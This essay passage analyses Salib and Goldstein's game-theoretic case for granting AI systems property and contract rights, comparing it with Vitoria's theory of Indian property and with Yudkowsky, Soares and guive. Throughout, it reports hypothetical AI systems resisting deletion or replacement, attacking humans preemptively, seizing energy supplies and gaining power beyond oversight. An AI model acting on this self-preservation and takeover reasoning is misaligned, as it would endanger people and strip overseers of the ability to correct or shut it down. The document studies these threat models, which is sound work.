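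The argument concerns AI systems about as capable as people, with goals that differ somewhat from their owners'. The law now treats an AI system as property, so a company may delete or retrain it at will. If the system's goals overlap with the company's by forty per cent and a replacement's would overlap by eighty, the company will want the replacement. Being replaced would stop the system from pursuing its own goals, so it has a reason to resist. Because the state would help the company, the system also has a reason to disable anyone who might interfere, and people who foresee this have a reason to strike first.

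Salib and Goldstein represent the choice with invented payoffs, treating all humans as one player and all AI systems as another:

| | Humans attack | Humans hold back |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI holds back | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side attacks, attacking brings 1,000 instead of nothing, and if the other side holds back, it brings 5,000 instead of 3,000. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have gotten 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

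The threat of punishment does not deter a system that already expects deletion, since it has nothing to lose. A right not to be deleted helps only on some assumptions. Suppose people keep making the system work for them but treat it less harshly. They must leave it more than 1,000, or it will attack. They must also keep more than 3,000 themselves, or they would gain more by leaving it alone. They can do both if they have 5,000 to divide, but not if they have 3,999. The system would have reason to doubt their promise, because whatever they leave to it is a loss to them.

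Nor could the two sides simply agree not to destroy each other. In Filan's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, a podcast interview, Salib asks what court anyone could go to "if all the judges are dead". He and Goldstein rely instead on small contracts, such as computing time in exchange for a new vaccine, which a court can enforce:

1. Without enforceable contracts, a buyer does best by taking the goods and not paying, and a seller by taking the money and not delivering, so they do not trade.
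2. A court that makes the cheat pay removes the gain from cheating. In the model, each party gains 3 from a completed trade and only 2 if either of them cheats.
3. Either party may still attack, for a gain of up to 5,000, but an attack ends all trade, whereas one trade can follow another.
4. After 1,667 trades at 3 each, a party has earned more than 5,000, so it does better to keep the peace.

An AI system needs property rights, because otherwise its owner could confiscate whatever it earned. It also needs a right to sue, because an offer from someone who is legally free to destroy it is closer to a threat than a bargain.

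The figure of 1,667 holds only if the parties value a distant gain as highly as an immediate one. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just require more trades. But if a party values each trade even 0.1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series of trades is worth only 3,000 to it, so it can never reach 5,000. Peace in the model therefore depends on how much the parties value future gains, as well as on rights.

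Even if both parties were patient, each would do better to attack if it expected the other to attack. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, while AI systems are too weak to be dangerous. People would then be giving up profit they could have taken by force, which is good evidence of peaceful intentions.

They also cite research on human conflicts. In one randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. The Dutch conquest of the Banda Islands is a counterexample, because trade gave the East India Company a reason to want the islands and the company was strong enough to take them.

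### When trade stops protecting people

Trade cannot keep the peace for long if people have nothing to sell. Salib and Goldstein think AI systems might buy human labour even if they were better than people at every task. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she saves money by paying an accountant $300 to do it. In the same way, an AI system that cared only about finding prime numbers might pay people to maintain its computers so that it could spend all its computing power on primes.

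This works only if people do not use up whatever the AI system is short of. People can live without advanced computer chips, but they need energy. Salib and Goldstein concede that a system short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

They also admit that rights could make an AI system more dangerous. A system of roughly human strength might use its earnings to become so powerful that it no longer feared people or needed their labour, and then attack with no risk of defeat. To prevent this, they would bar AI systems from improving their own abilities without human oversight, and from investing in weapons or political influence. The law would recognise a system's contracts and property only while it obeyed these rules. They would also deny AI systems any general right to privacy or to copy themselves. People could keep a way to hurt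 an attacker, such as the ability to cripple advanced chip production in an emergency.

Salib and Goldstein think that rights would make no difference to an AI system already too strong to fear people, because it would attack whether or not it had rights.

### Property rules that leave people out

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares respond to the hope that AI systems would respect human property because they need property law themselves in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that AI systems could keep such rules among themselves and leave people out. Other systems would not consider an AI a thief for taking things from people, just as nobody considers a man a thief for taking eggs from a hen in his barn. They add that AI systems might be able to check one another's honesty by inspecting one another's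 minds, which people could not do.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that until relatively recently, people did not respect even the property of other human cultures. They compare a future in which humans still own most of the Earth to a city whose laws give most of the property to mice, and they do not expect the human residents to obey them for long. They also doubt that there will be several AI systems of similar strength, and a single dominant system would have no rivals to reassure.

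In *The case for AI property rights*, the blogger guive argues that if AI systems took everything from people, each system would fear that it was next. guive compares this to the position of Alaska. The other American states could amend the constitution, defeat Alaska in a war and take its wealth, roughly a trillion dollars. guive thinks they refrain mainly because nobody would trust property afterwards and the economy would collapse. Unlike Salib and Goldstein's model, this argument does not require AI systems to want human labour.

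It fails if one system dominates, if AI systems can coordinate almost perfectly, or if they settle on a property rule that protects only AI systems. guive thinks these outcomes are less likely if AI arrives gradually, because AI systems would then join mixed organisations under existing law before they could do without people.

The Spanish conquest supports Yudkowsky and Soares's position more than guive's. Spaniards took land and gold from Indians while still recognising one another's property. The rule of discovery that Marshall described was likewise an agreement among Europeans. guive points out that the conquistadors did not seize all the property of the peoples they conquered, but keeping some property did not protect Indians from forced labour, since an encomendero could make them work for him without owning their fields.

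guive also cites the removal of the Cherokees from their land in the nineteenth century, which made it harder for other tribes to trust American offers. This harmed the United States in its dealings with Indians, but guive gives no evidence that it made white Americans doubt their own titles. Expropriation seems to frighten people who think they might be treated the same way, so the argument depends on whether AI systems would see themselves as part of the same group as human owners.

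### Who counts as an owner

Vitoria does appear in writing about AI, but on a different subject. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, cite him while arguing that foreign companies and governments that adopt the European Union's AI rules do not thereby accept the Union's authority. They treat him as an early example of Europeans imposing their own standards as universal. They quote him as allowing war on Indians who refuse Christianity. He rejected that ground, though he did allow war on Indians who obstructed preaching. His rule that fear invalidates consent would have supported their argument better, since they say companies comply to avoid fines and exclusion from the European market.

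None of these writers applies Vitoria to whether people would keep their property alongside AI systems, so the comparison that follows is this report's own.

Vitoria held that human beings can own things by nature, whatever their abilities. Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems property rights by law to make people safer, and they accept that people might override those rights for the same reason. An AI system's property would therefore be less secure in principle than an Indian's was for Vitoria. Salib and Goldstein ask only whether a system responds rationally to incentives. They avoid the question Vitoria would have asked, whether anyone can wrong it, because they doubt that philosophy and science can answer it reliably.

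Salib and Goldstein assume that humans legally own their property, but in their model that property is safe only while AI systems gain more from trade than from taking it. For Vitoria, a people with nothing to sell would still own its land, so people would have a just complaint if an AI system took theirs. They would still need some way to enforce it.

### Which refusals are wrongs

A right to contract is a right to deal with someone who is willing. If an AI system offers to buy computing time, the owner of the computers can refuse without wronging it. He wrongs it only if he agrees and then breaks the agreement.

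Vitoria also left private owners free not to sell, but he did not let rulers turn harmless foreigners away without cause. Under Salib and Goldstein's proposal, AI systems would get their right to trade from the legislature. If the legislature later forbade citizens to deal with AI systems, it would be withdrawing a right it had created, and the systems could not appeal to a higher law of nations.

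Refusing to trade could still be dangerous, because AI systems need computing power for any goal and people own the computers. If people stopped selling computing power, the systems would have no contract to enforce, but they would also lose their reason to keep the peace. For Vitoria, a closed port gave foreigners a justification for war, whereas in the model a general refusal to trade makes war likely whether or not it is justified.

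### Who judges, and with what force

Salib and Goldstein rely on courts, whereas Vitoria, who had no court above princes, let an injured prince judge his own case. A court is a great improvement for ordinary contracts, but the judges would at first be human. An AI system suing a human would be in something like the position of an Indian ruler whose case was being decided by Charles V's advisers. Salib and Goldstein leave open how courts should change to accommodate AI systems. If AI systems later became strong enough to ignore the courts, people would have no impartial judge either.

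The ordinary remedy for a broken contract is money, and a system that broke the law could lose its property or its permission to trade. These remedies are much milder than the conquest Vitoria allowed as a last resort. But Salib and Goldstein want harsher penalties when a system tries to gain forbidden power. They would base the penalty on how much the act helped the system become ungovernable, even if it had harmed nobody yet.

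Vitoria thought that punishment should fit the wrong, and that nobody should be killed for a fault they had not yet committed. A harsher rule for AI systems is understandable if people might not survive a single failure. But an AI system could use the same reasoning against people who were preparing defences, since those defences would make the system easier to control.

### Clauses that would reopen Vitoria's route to conquest

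A duty to grant AI systems access would come closest to reviving Vitoria's right of commerce. A statute might require every data centre to sell computing time to any AI system that did no harm, or a treaty might forbid countries to keep AI traders out. Refusing would then be a wrong. If courts only awarded damages for it, the duty would be like a railway's duty to carry any passenger who pays. The duty would become dangerous if AI systems could enforce it themselves. The exception for harm would not be enough protection, because Vitoria's right had one too and he left the visitors' king to judge whether it applied.

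A clause that let one party decide the other had broken a contract and then seize property without going to court would also be risky. Grotius allowed merchants something similar, which suited a company with armed ships. An AI system that controlled a port's cranes or a bank's payments might be able to seize property without them.

Making ownership depend on competence would recreate the title to rule that Vitoria would neither affirm nor condemn, which was government for the Indians' own good. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting AI systems rights as soon as they can use them to their own benefit, and compare these systems with children, who can cancel their contracts in most American states. This is a reasonable test for when to give rights to a machine, but as a general rule about who may own things, it would put people at risk. A far more capable AI system could claim that people managed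 their land and computers badly, and then, like the king of Spain, take control without denying that they were the owners.

The rule about children's contracts is safer than guardianship in this respect because it lets a child escape a bad bargain without giving the other party control of what the child owns.
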